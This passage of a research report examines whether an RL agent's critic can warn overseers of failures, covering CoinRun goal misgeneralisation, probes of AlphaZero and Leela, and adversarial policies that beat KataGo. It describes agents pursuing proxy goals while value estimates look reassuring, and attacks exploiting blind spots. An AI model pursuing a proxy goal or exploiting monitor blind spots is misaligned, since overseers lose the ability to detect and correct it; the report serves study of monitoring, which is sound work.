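Because a list of thousands of activations would be no easier to read than the network itself, the researchers grouped activations that tended to contribute together, looked at the image patches that activated each group most strongly, and named the groups by hand. One group responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. A coloured overlay on the game showed which objects raised the value estimate and which lowered it.

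Most features raised or lowered the value estimate as expected, but some did not. In one image, the buzzsaw feature raised the estimate at one spot and lowered it at an adjacent spot. The researchers' best guess was that the critic can divide credit arbitrarily among things that occur together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The critic can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. Its forecasts will be about equally good in each case, so no ordinary level would reveal which division it had learned.

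### Searching for errors and testing the explanation

The trained agent failed about 1 in 200 levels, and the researchers could usually work out why from the overlay. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of the saw, so it drifted too far right, and the saw came back into view too late. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they can't show how often, or how early, a falling estimate would have given warning.

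For a broader search, they did not rely on drops in the estimate. They used a quantity called the generalised advantage estimate, which adds up the prediction errors from a given step onwards:

δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0.95, each later error counts about 5% less than the one before. An unusually high or low sum means something unexpected happened or the critic's forecast was off. Computing the sum requires the steps that follow, so it works better for reviewing recorded games than as a live alarm.

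The search turned up what Hilton and colleagues called hallucinations, in which the network responded to an object that was not there. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, registered as a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% for a single step because the agent itself, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, registered as a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. An alarm on sudden drops would have gone off at the second error, even though there was no buzzsaw.

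A plausible overlay can still be wrong, so the researchers tested theirs by editing the network. If v is the direction in the middle layer that corresponds to a feature, multiplying the activations by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² deletes whatever lies along v and leaves the rest alone. An agent without its buzzsaw feature should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Each version of the agent played 10,000 levels, with these rates of failure by cause:

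| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. The second was slightly less selective, perhaps because enemies can turn round. These are strong results for an interpretability method, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour and got it. But the last row shows that when buzzsaws really were invisible, the agent hit them far more often than the edited agent did, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the researchers missed.

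The edits also point to a weakness in any critic that shares a network with the policy. The edited layer feeds both, so if an agent runs into a buzzsaw because that layer no longer registers it, the critic has lost the same information and its value estimate will probably be high. Hilton and colleagues counted failures and did not report the estimates that preceded them, but anyone monitoring the critic should expect faults of this kind to come without warning.

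### The diversity hypothesis

The readable features appeared mainly in the layer that picks out objects, and only when the agent had trained on many game levels. CoinRun's generator randomises the layout of objects but keeps the drawings and rules the same. This led Hilton and colleagues to the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, if and only if its training varies enough at that level. An agent that sees little variety can get by on memorised details, which rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise.

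To test this, they trained pairs of agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Two researchers, who weren't told the number of levels, then judged how many of each agent's features made sense. With 100 training levels, the agents completed about 63% of levels they had never seen, and the judges rated 20% of the features interpretable on average. With 10,000 levels the figures were 97% and 68%, and with 100,000 they were 99% and 84%. All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels.

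The judging was rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The judges could guess how many levels an agent had trained on from the shape of its value estimates, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

In an agent trained on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly from start to finish, which someone monitoring it could mistake for a plan going well. The critic had apparently memorised how many steps remained, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

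Other work on these games concerns the link between variety and general skill more than interpretability. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen suite of generated games, including a version of CoinRun, describes an extreme case in which agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels became competent at the early ones but learned almost nothing about levels in general. The moved-coin experiments later showed that varying the layout was not enough, because the coin's position had never varied in training.

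### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 generated Procgen levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to a random place that the agents could reach, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

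The group also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it behaved the same way. Attribution overlays had shown coins raising its value estimate, yet it ran past a coin in an unfamiliar place. An attribution made on familiar levels evidently isn't enough to predict what the agent will do on unfamiliar ones.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it, so success rates alone would understate the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

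When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. They produced similar failures in other games. A mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect more than it needed.

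### What the critic had learned

Moving the coin showed that the policy was at fault, but the critic might still have assigned the coin a high value. If so, a person watching the value estimate could have seen that the agent was skipping something good.

The group first tried to check this in a write-up on a research forum, where they applied Hilton's tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. A single feature had detected coins in ordinary levels, but now several features did, and they mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. They also plotted the value estimate over one episode. It may have reacted slightly to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent neared the end wall.

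A commenter accepted the account of the agent's behaviour but found several problems with the attribution analysis. The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, which shows the player's speed in a corner of the image, but the test levels came from the Procgen version, which doesn't. The test therefore differed from training more than the researchers had realised, and the missing speed display could have caused some of the changes. The researchers had also used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure attribution, so the old coin feature might still have contributed to the estimate but too weakly to be chosen. If it did contribute less, the network might have been detecting the coin less well, or detecting it and giving it less weight, and the analysis didn't show which. Finally, the image patches that activate a feature most strongly are extreme examples,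 so even if nearly all of them show coins, the feature can still respond mostly to other things.

These objections are good, and the published paper avoids them by leaving that analysis out and using a simpler comparison. Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's estimates for each group. The average was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else. The presence of a coin made no significant difference at any stage. The critic had learned to value the end of the level, a proxy that had always appeared with the coin.

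The paper also maps how strongly each pixel affects the value estimate. The end wall stands out at least as much as the coin in these maps. But the researchers, like Hilton's group, found the direction of the effects hard to interpret, and they could not rule out from the maps alone that the coin mattered somewhat. Comparing images with and without the coin was more convincing because only the coin changed.

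In a further experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested whether the policy pursued what the critic valued by letting the agent walk through the end wall. If it did, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. In the episode they plotted, the value estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The critic had learned to value touching the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. The researchers describe the policy's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

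Training had not penalised this disagreement, because levels ended at the coin. The agent never got past the wall, and both goals led to the same actions. The researchers add that a policy could go wrong like this even if its critic had learned the true value function. This gives some support to the view that an agent's preferences may sit partly in its policy (see "The proposal to read an agent's motives from its critic"). If an agent acts without planning, even a perfect critic would not reliably predict what it will do.

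### What an observer would have seen

Suppose the agent needs 60 steps to reach the end wall, jumps over the coin after 30, and has no risk of dying on the way. A critic that predicts the reward at the wall will give about 0.94 at the start, 0.97 as the agent passes the coin and nearly 1 at the wall. The estimate should fall to 0 once the agent passes the coin, because this agent never turns back, but it keeps rising.

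The prediction error would have given no sign either. As the agent passes the coin, the estimate goes from 0.970 to 0.971 and no reward arrives, which is what the critic forecast:

δ = 0 + 0.999 × 0.971 − 0.970 ≈ 0

The critic assigns a high value to contact with the wall, so its estimate may stay near 1 for as long as the agent keeps jumping against it, even though the forecast reward never appears. The error at each step is then only 0.999 − 1 = −0.001. The weighted sum that Hilton and colleagues used to search for errors comes to about −0.02, smaller in magnitude than the roughly −0.03 produced by the background shape that registered as a coin. To notice the failure, an observer would have to wait until time ran out and compare the total reward, 0, with the earlier forecast of nearly 1.

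So the value estimate would not have warned an observer. It was high and rising, which correctly indicated that the agent was about to reach the end of the level, but an observer would naturally have thought it meant the agent was about to reach the coin. This was harmless in the game, but the estimate would have looked the same if the agent had run past something that mattered.

The permeable wall does suggest another signal. If an agent keeps moving from situations with high estimates to situations with lower ones when it could have stayed put, its policy is inconsistent with its critic. A program could check for this without any information about coins or walls. In CoinRun, the signal would appear long after the agent had passed the coin, and if the wall were solid, it might never appear. This inconsistency is less likely in agents such as MuZero, whose search uses value estimates to choose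 actions, though their critics can learn the wrong thing just as easily.

Reading the critic was much more useful as a test before deployment. Comparing images revealed a fault that did not show at all in the agent's results on ordinary levels. But the researchers knew which images to compare because they had already seen the agent run past the coin.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft on CoinRun agents, proposes a way to search for such faults without knowing where to look. The researchers trained a network to simulate the game and adjusted the simulated episodes to produce large drops in the value estimate. They suggest searching the same way for situations that the agent values highly but people consider bad. The draft contains no statistics, so it is not yet evidence that the search works. A person would also still have to recognise the bad situations.

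### Later work on agents of this kind

These agents were small even by the standards of their time, but researchers have kept using them because the failure is easy to reproduce. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to build an alarm that would detect the failure as the agent played. Whenever the alarm went off, a second agent that had trained with moved coins chose the next action. The alarms they tested measured the policy's uncertainty about its next action, not the value estimate, so they test the monitoring of value estimates only indirectly.

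Over 1,000 levels, the alarms helped the agent get more coins. But they went off most often at the far right wall, after the agent had missed the coin, and rarely at the coin. Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better. An anomaly detector that read the agent's internal features did about as well as random requests, and its alarms showed no connection to the appearance of the coin.

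Trinh and colleagues then trained two alarms on the moved-coin levels to see how good an alarm could be. One received the game image. It called for help on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the agent's internal features, and it called for help on 6.1% of steps with a coin present and 13.4% without. It had learned to call for help near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin.

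This seems to conflict with the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found, but the two groups studied different agents and layers. Hilton's feature was in the middle of the network's image processing, while Trinh and colleagues read the last layer before the policy's output. A network can detect a coin early on and later discard that information because it isn't needed for going right. An alarm that reads only the later layer could not then recover it.

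Giving the critic its own network may only partly solve the problem of shared faults. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what changes when the policy and critic no longer share a network, using agents trained on Procgen games. The critic's features held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in and 41% more about value, while the policy's features held 20% less about the level. A separate critic thus specialises in forecasting, partly by recognising particular levels. It may register things that the policy misses, which would help a monitor, but its knowledge of training levels is likely to be of little use, or misleading, on unfamiliar ones.

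Other researchers have found or prevented wrong goals without using the critic. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which a person can read as a series of simple tests. In a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner, a person could see from the tree that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and trials with a moved goal confirmed this. The CoinRun critic gave no such advance warning, but this method needs a policy small enough to read. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to prevent wrong goals by changing which levels an agent trains on. When its agents failed, they still did well at the proxy goal, so they had kept their skills.

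Training history can also help to predict an agent's goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, changing the target halfway through for some of them. They then offered the agents pairs of objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent even among combinations they had never met. Shape usually counted for more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. In one of Langosco's mazes, however, an agent trained to reach a yellow line followed colour instead, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which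 feature an agent comes to prefer seems to depend on the details, but Brown and Young's method predicts much of it from the training history, without reading the critic.

Armstrong and colleagues instead used a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and the algorithm produced two guesses at what the original reward had been for. One gave high scores for reaching the right-hand end and the other for reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent trained on the average of both guesses, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

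## What probes found behind the value estimates of chess and Hex programs

A chess program is easier to study than the CoinRun agent because its plans are lists of legal moves that anyone who knows the game can follow, and because players have long had names for what makes a position good, such as extra pieces or a safe king. If a critic's scores can be explained at all, they should be easiest to explain in a game like chess. Most attempts to explain them have used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, or programs with the same design.

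### The value before search and after it

AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, searches with the real rules of the game instead of a learned world model, so every position it examines could occur on a board. A single neural network takes a position and produces a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value predicts the result on the same −1 to +1 scale that MuZero uses.

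Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, set out how the search combines them. Beginning at the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest total of

Q + cP√(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Here P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried that move, ΣN is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position, and c is a constant. Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move so far. The second term steers the search towards moves that have a high policy probability or have seldom been tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the search includes that score in the average Q of every move on the path. As in MuZero, the program then chooses its real move based on the number of tries.

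A position therefore has one value straight from the network and another after search, and the two can differ widely. Suppose the network scores the position after some move at 0.6. The search then reaches three later positions, which the network scores at −0.8, −0.9 and −0.7 for the same player. The average of the four scores is (0.6 − 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.7) / 4 = −0.45. Someone who watched only the network's first score would think the move was good, even though the search results already showed it was bad.

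The gap between the two numbers is useful because it shows, before any real move, that the continuation holds something the network missed at first. But Q is an average, so it responds slowly. If 100 tries have averaged 0.6 and the next one reaches a position that is certain to lose, Q falls only to 0.58. A monitor would notice the loss sooner by reading the scores of the individual positions.

Training moves the value output towards the final results of games and the policy output towards the share of tries the search gave each move. It does not require the two outputs to be consistent with each other.

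### Explaining the score with human concepts

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of what lies behind these outputs. The researchers chose concepts that a computer can calculate for any position, many of them taken from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. For each concept, they trained probes, which are small models, to predict the concept's value from the activations in one layer of AlphaZero's network. Many human concepts could be read from the activations in this way. The researchers repeated this for different layers and for versions of the network saved during training, which showed where and when each concept became readable.

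A successful probe can show that the network contains information about a concept such as king safety without showing that the concept affects the score. The researchers therefore also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the Stockfish concepts. Early in training, material (the pieces each side has left) was an important factor in the prediction, but it became less important as subtler concepts such as king safety became more so. Human beginners similarly count pieces before they learn to judge a position.

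This partly explains why a position scores highly. Suppose such a regression adds 0.1 to the predicted value for each extra pawn's worth of material and 0.05 for each point of king safety. A position with 3 extra pawns and 2 points of king safety then has a predicted value of 0.4. If AlphaZero also scores it at 0.4, material and king safety plausibly explain the score. If AlphaZero scores it at 0.9, they leave more than half of the score unexplained. A monitor could look more closely at positions with a large unexplained remainder, although a brilliant plan would produce one as readily as a faulty critic.

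The same caution applies to these weights as to the CoinRun overlays, because a regression can also divide credit arbitrarily between things that occur together, such as material and mobility. This problem probably doesn't explain the broad shift from material towards king safety, but it might distort the exact weight of a concept at a given moment.

Two later results hint that AlphaZero's activations hold information for which chess players have no established word. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in the activations that separate positions with a concept from positions without it, then tested how often each direction ranked such pairs correctly on unseen positions. A random direction would do so about half the time. In the two layers they tested in the network's value branch, directions for the presence of particular pieces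 ranked 98% and 95% of pairs correctly, but directions for the Stockfish concepts only 75% and 73%. They also fed the network 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games. In a late layer shared by both outputs, the activations varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games.

Schut and colleagues also found that probes needed more examples to find individual pieces in the value branch than in the policy branch. They explain that the value branch has to compress the whole position into one number, so it may merge bishops and knights into a single quantity. Someone who wants to know the reasons for a score may have to look well before the layer that produces it, as with the CoinRun agent whose last layer no longer represented the coin.

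### When the value output lags behind

Hex allows a more precise test of what a program knows, because its basic patterns have exact definitions. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. In the simplest pattern, the bridge, two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the owner can take the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

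In *Evaluation beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied nine such concepts in AlphaZero-style programs. They trained each probe on about 2,000 boards. To test whether the program could act on a concept, they also built boards where using it was the only way to win. The search began to use concepts before probes could find them in the network. This order makes sense because the network learns from the moves the search favors and the results of its games. During training, the value after search can therefore reflect knowledge that the network's own value output lacks.

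The probes also became better at recognising dead cells, which are empty cells that can no longer affect the result. Yet at the end of training the program still wasted moves on such cells in a quarter of the tests. The network may hold the information without using it. A more mundane possibility is that the program had already won those games, so wasting a move made no difference.

The value estimates suggest that the program treated all winning moves as about equally good. In one position from the program's own games, Black had three guaranteed connections and could not lose. Every available move had a value above 0.99, including moves that did nothing. In 49 of 100 continuations from that position, the program took more moves than necessary. Its training has no discount factor, so a win in ten moves is worth as much as a win in two. The estimates were correct, but they gave almost no information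 about which plan the program would choose or why.

Grupen and colleagues looked for errors in value estimates, using games small enough for a computer to work out the true result of each position. Their AlphaZero program learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly. They then compared its value output with the true result for every legal position, using the squared difference as the error. Since results are −1, 0 or +1, an error above 1 means that the value output favoured the wrong player. Many positions had errors this large. In about 4% of positions the error was above 3, which means that the value output confidently predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. The errors were worst for positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. In some of these positions, the policy output picked the winning move even though the value output predicted a loss.

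Nobody could have discovered this by watching the program play, because its search kept it away from the positions its critic misjudged. To reach such positions in larger games, the researchers made AlphaZero play its lowest-rated move at every turn for 100,000 games. They collected 10,241 endgame positions with errors above 1 in a four-by-four version of noughts and crosses, where the average error was 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, where it was 2.36. Because the positions were selected for their large errors, these averages don't measure how often the critic errs in normal play. In the four-by-four game, three separately trained programs all misjudged the positions and agreed on the wrong winner, so comparing their critics would have been a poor way to catch these errors.

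The researchers also measured how much AlphaZero's policy and value outputs conflict. They turned the value output into a second policy by giving each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the value of the position it leads to, and calculated how far AlphaZero's policy diverged from it. This measure overstates the conflict. If one of five moves wins, the other four lose, and the value output scores all five perfectly, the second policy gives the winning move only 65%. A policy that correctly gives that move 100% then diverges by 0.43, even though the two outputs agree. The average in the four-by-four collection was 1.41, so a good part of the conflict there is probably real, but smaller readings are hard to interpret.

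The same work also produced a check that needs no constructed policy. Rotating or reflecting a noughts-and-crosses board cannot change who is winning, so if the critic scores the rotated board differently, at least one of the scores is wrong. A monitor could run this test without knowing the true result. Grupen and colleagues used it to choose extra training positions, and also let the value output pick some of the moves during training. Together, these changes cut the average error in the four-by-four collection from 2.63 to 1.20 and the divergence from 1.41 to 0.33. However, few tasks outside board games have such symmetries.

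### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

The regression on Stockfish concepts can explain a score only in terms that people already have. Schut and colleagues tried to find the missing terms by starting from AlphaZero's own preferences between plans. For a given position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with lines that it had rejected because of a lower value or fewer tries. Then they looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

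v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Among the directions that fit, they chose one that used as few activations as possible. They reversed the inequality for things that a good plan avoids, and they left out pairs of lines with nearly equal scores, since the choice between those could be arbitrary.

Fewer than 2 in 100 of the candidate directions passed both of the researchers' tests. The first test, which removed 97.6% of the candidates, kept a concept only if a weaker version of the network, after training on example positions, chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. The second test compared AlphaZero's games with human ones to check for novelty, and removed 27.1% of the rest.

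Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the survivors. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and solved a new set based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the numbers are small, the puzzles in the two sets may have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move.

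In one puzzle, a higher score alone would have shown the grandmaster that AlphaZero's line was better, but not why. AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to attack, which invited Black to push a pawn, and then moved the bishop back. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's bishop ended up, which looks simpler but doesn't invite the pawn push. The pushed pawn weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and come out ahead. The grandmaster understood this after studying the line and called the bishop move clever.

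Of all the work on these programs, this comes nearest to explaining why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another, but the explanation still depended heavily on people. The method produces a direction in a list of numbers and a set of example positions, and the grandmasters and researchers had to work out what the examples had in common. Few other people in the world could have done this. In a field where no human expert is close to the machine's level, examples like these might mean nothing to anyone.

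### From correlation to cause

All the probes described so far find information that accompanies a high score, but that information may not be what produces the score. This is a particular problem for Schut's directions, because the researchers selected them to separate preferred lines from rejected ones, and anything that usually accompanies a winning plan would do that. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) lists the difficulty of separating causal effects among the main obstacles to interpreting trained agents, along with convincing but wrong explanations.

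Editing the network can answer the objection, as it did for the CoinRun agent's buzzsaw feature. Schut and colleagues tried this with concepts that people had already labelled. For each strategic theme, they took a set of 100 puzzles and shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly in the direction of the theme's concept. The policy then solved more of the puzzles, so these directions influence the choice of move. The improvement was largest for the directions that had done best on unseen positions. The researchers did not measure the effect on the value output, and they tested only familiar themes, so we don't know whether the newly discovered concepts raise the value output.

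Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough causal tests, reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They used only its policy output and turned off search, so the network had to choose a move immediately from a single position. They wanted to know whether it works out future moves internally or relies on rules of thumb about what good positions look like.

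The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on the original board, replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board, and let the computation finish. If the answer changed a lot, the replaced activations had held information the network needed.

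The network was using information about the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. Replacing the tenth-layer activations on that move's destination square reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the move about to be played, the largest effect from any other square was equivalent, on average, to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

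Jenner and colleagues then found part of the route this information takes. Attention heads are components that copy information between squares, and one head in the twelfth layer often passed information from the square of the future move to the square of the immediate one. Setting that connection to zero did more damage than setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles it was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. The researchers also trained a probe that identified the future move with 92% accuracy. The probe alone would be open to the objection about correlation, but together with the two interventions it is good evidence that Leela looks ahead.

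This explains the choice of a move by linking it to the later move that makes it worthwhile. But it concerns the policy, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the same information raises Leela's value output. Their method could be used to test this by replacing the activations for the future move and checking whether the score falls. A simpler test would be to change one piece on the board and compare the scores, much as Langosco and colleagues compared images with and without a coin. That would show what the score depends on, but not how the network computes it.

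The puzzles were also a favourable sample, because the researchers chose positions that seemed to require look-ahead and that Leela had solved. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move. Cruz also found that Leela represents several possible lines of play, and that the extent of its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

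*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails in them or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general expectations about which moves are good, can override look-ahead. A network can therefore represent what a move leads to, and even use that information in its computation, while its final output follows the priors. This is the most worrying case for monitoring because, if value outputs behave the same way, a critic could give a plan a high score even though an earlier layer had already represented the reply that defeats it.

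## A Go program that was sure of winning games it lost

KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search, much as AlphaZero does, and estimates its chance of winning at every move. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying all of them.

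Researchers still use KataGo's win rates as reference values, as *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) does when it tests how well language models judge Go moves. KataGo makes mistakes in normal play. In *Analysing KataGo* (2024), it succeeded in 90.8% of matches against a solver that plays perfectly. But no human had found a way to beat it consistently when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for one (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

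### An opponent trained to find errors

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The new program, called the adversary, learned in a similar way but played only against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but could not see the network's weights. As the adversary improved, the researchers gave it stronger versions of KataGo to play. Training therefore rewarded it for finding KataGo's mistakes, even ones a competent person would not make.

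The first adversary got KataGo's network, playing without search, to pass too early, ending the game while it was behind on points. In all 250 of these games that the researchers examined, KataGo's win estimate was above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

A simple rule against early passing stopped this adversary completely, so the researchers trained another against the protected program. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large group of stones that looped round and joined up with itself, then captured the whole ring. It also beat KataGo without the protection:

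| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

A visit is one pass of the search down a line of play. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at about 128 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary plays at the level of a novice and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its approach from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server, without computer help.

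### The win estimate through a lost game

In a typical loss, KataGo's win estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring.

Wang and colleagues describe a game in which KataGo searched 1,600 visits per move. Its win estimate passed 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage from that position. At move 74 the adversary began to surround a ring of KataGo's stones, which took more than 100 moves. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the moves needed. After move 189 nothing could save the ring, and the game went on for another 109 moves.

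Until move 189, KataGo would have won with correct play. The estimate was misleading because KataGo was not going to play correctly. A person who saw 99% on the screen would have had no reason to take over, although doing so would have won the game.

The researchers located the last move that could have saved KataGo in each of 50 games it lost, 25 with a modest amount of search and 25 with 10 million visits. On average, that move came 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 in the second. If the estimate collapses one move before the capture, the warning comes five to seven moves too late. This calculation combines figures from different sets of games, and the estimate may have fallen earlier in some of them, but the warning evidently usually came after the last chance to save the game.

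Watching the prediction error would not have given an earlier warning. While the game continues and the estimate stays at 0.99 from one move to the next, the error is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. When the estimate drops to 0.01, the error is 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. An error that large would trigger any alarm, but the ring is already lost by then.

Measuring lead time from the end of the game would greatly overstate the warning, because KataGo often played on long after the deciding move. On average, its forecasts in lost games became about as accurate as in normal games 40 to 50 moves before the end. In one of the expert's games on the public server, the ring was beyond saving nearly 40 moves before its capture, and the program resigned only after the capture.

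### Why the critic misjudged the rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a post on LessWrong. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a large group, the network probably passes subtotals from stone to stone. This works if the group has branches but no loop. In a ring, the subtotals can go all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties again.

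Suppose a ring has 3 liberties and the stones surrounding it have 5. Each side is trying to fill the other's liberties first, so the ring will lose. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets 6, and the ring appears to be winning.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept the other important features, KataGo no longer misjudged them. Wang and colleagues found the same with pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. The same player was winning in both positions, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently. Wu also estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than 1 in 1,000 normal games, so KataGo had little chance to learn a better way of counting.

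More search helped because a line of play that reaches the capture shows the loss on the board, regardless of how the critic evaluates rings. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win with a search of 1,600 visits. With 50,000 visits, it chose a winning move in five of the positions, and with 500,000, it did so in eight.

But the search uses the same faulty critic to score every position before the capture, and the number of lines grows quickly with their length. If ten moves are worth considering at each turn, there are 1,000 lines three moves long and 100 million lines eight moves long. Moves that only postpone the capture make the lines even longer. The adversary had also trained against KataGo with more search, which probably explains why its traps against the 10-million-visit version were deeper. The researchers took five games that KataGo had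 lost with 1 million visits per move, returned to the last position it could still have won, and gave it 1 billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

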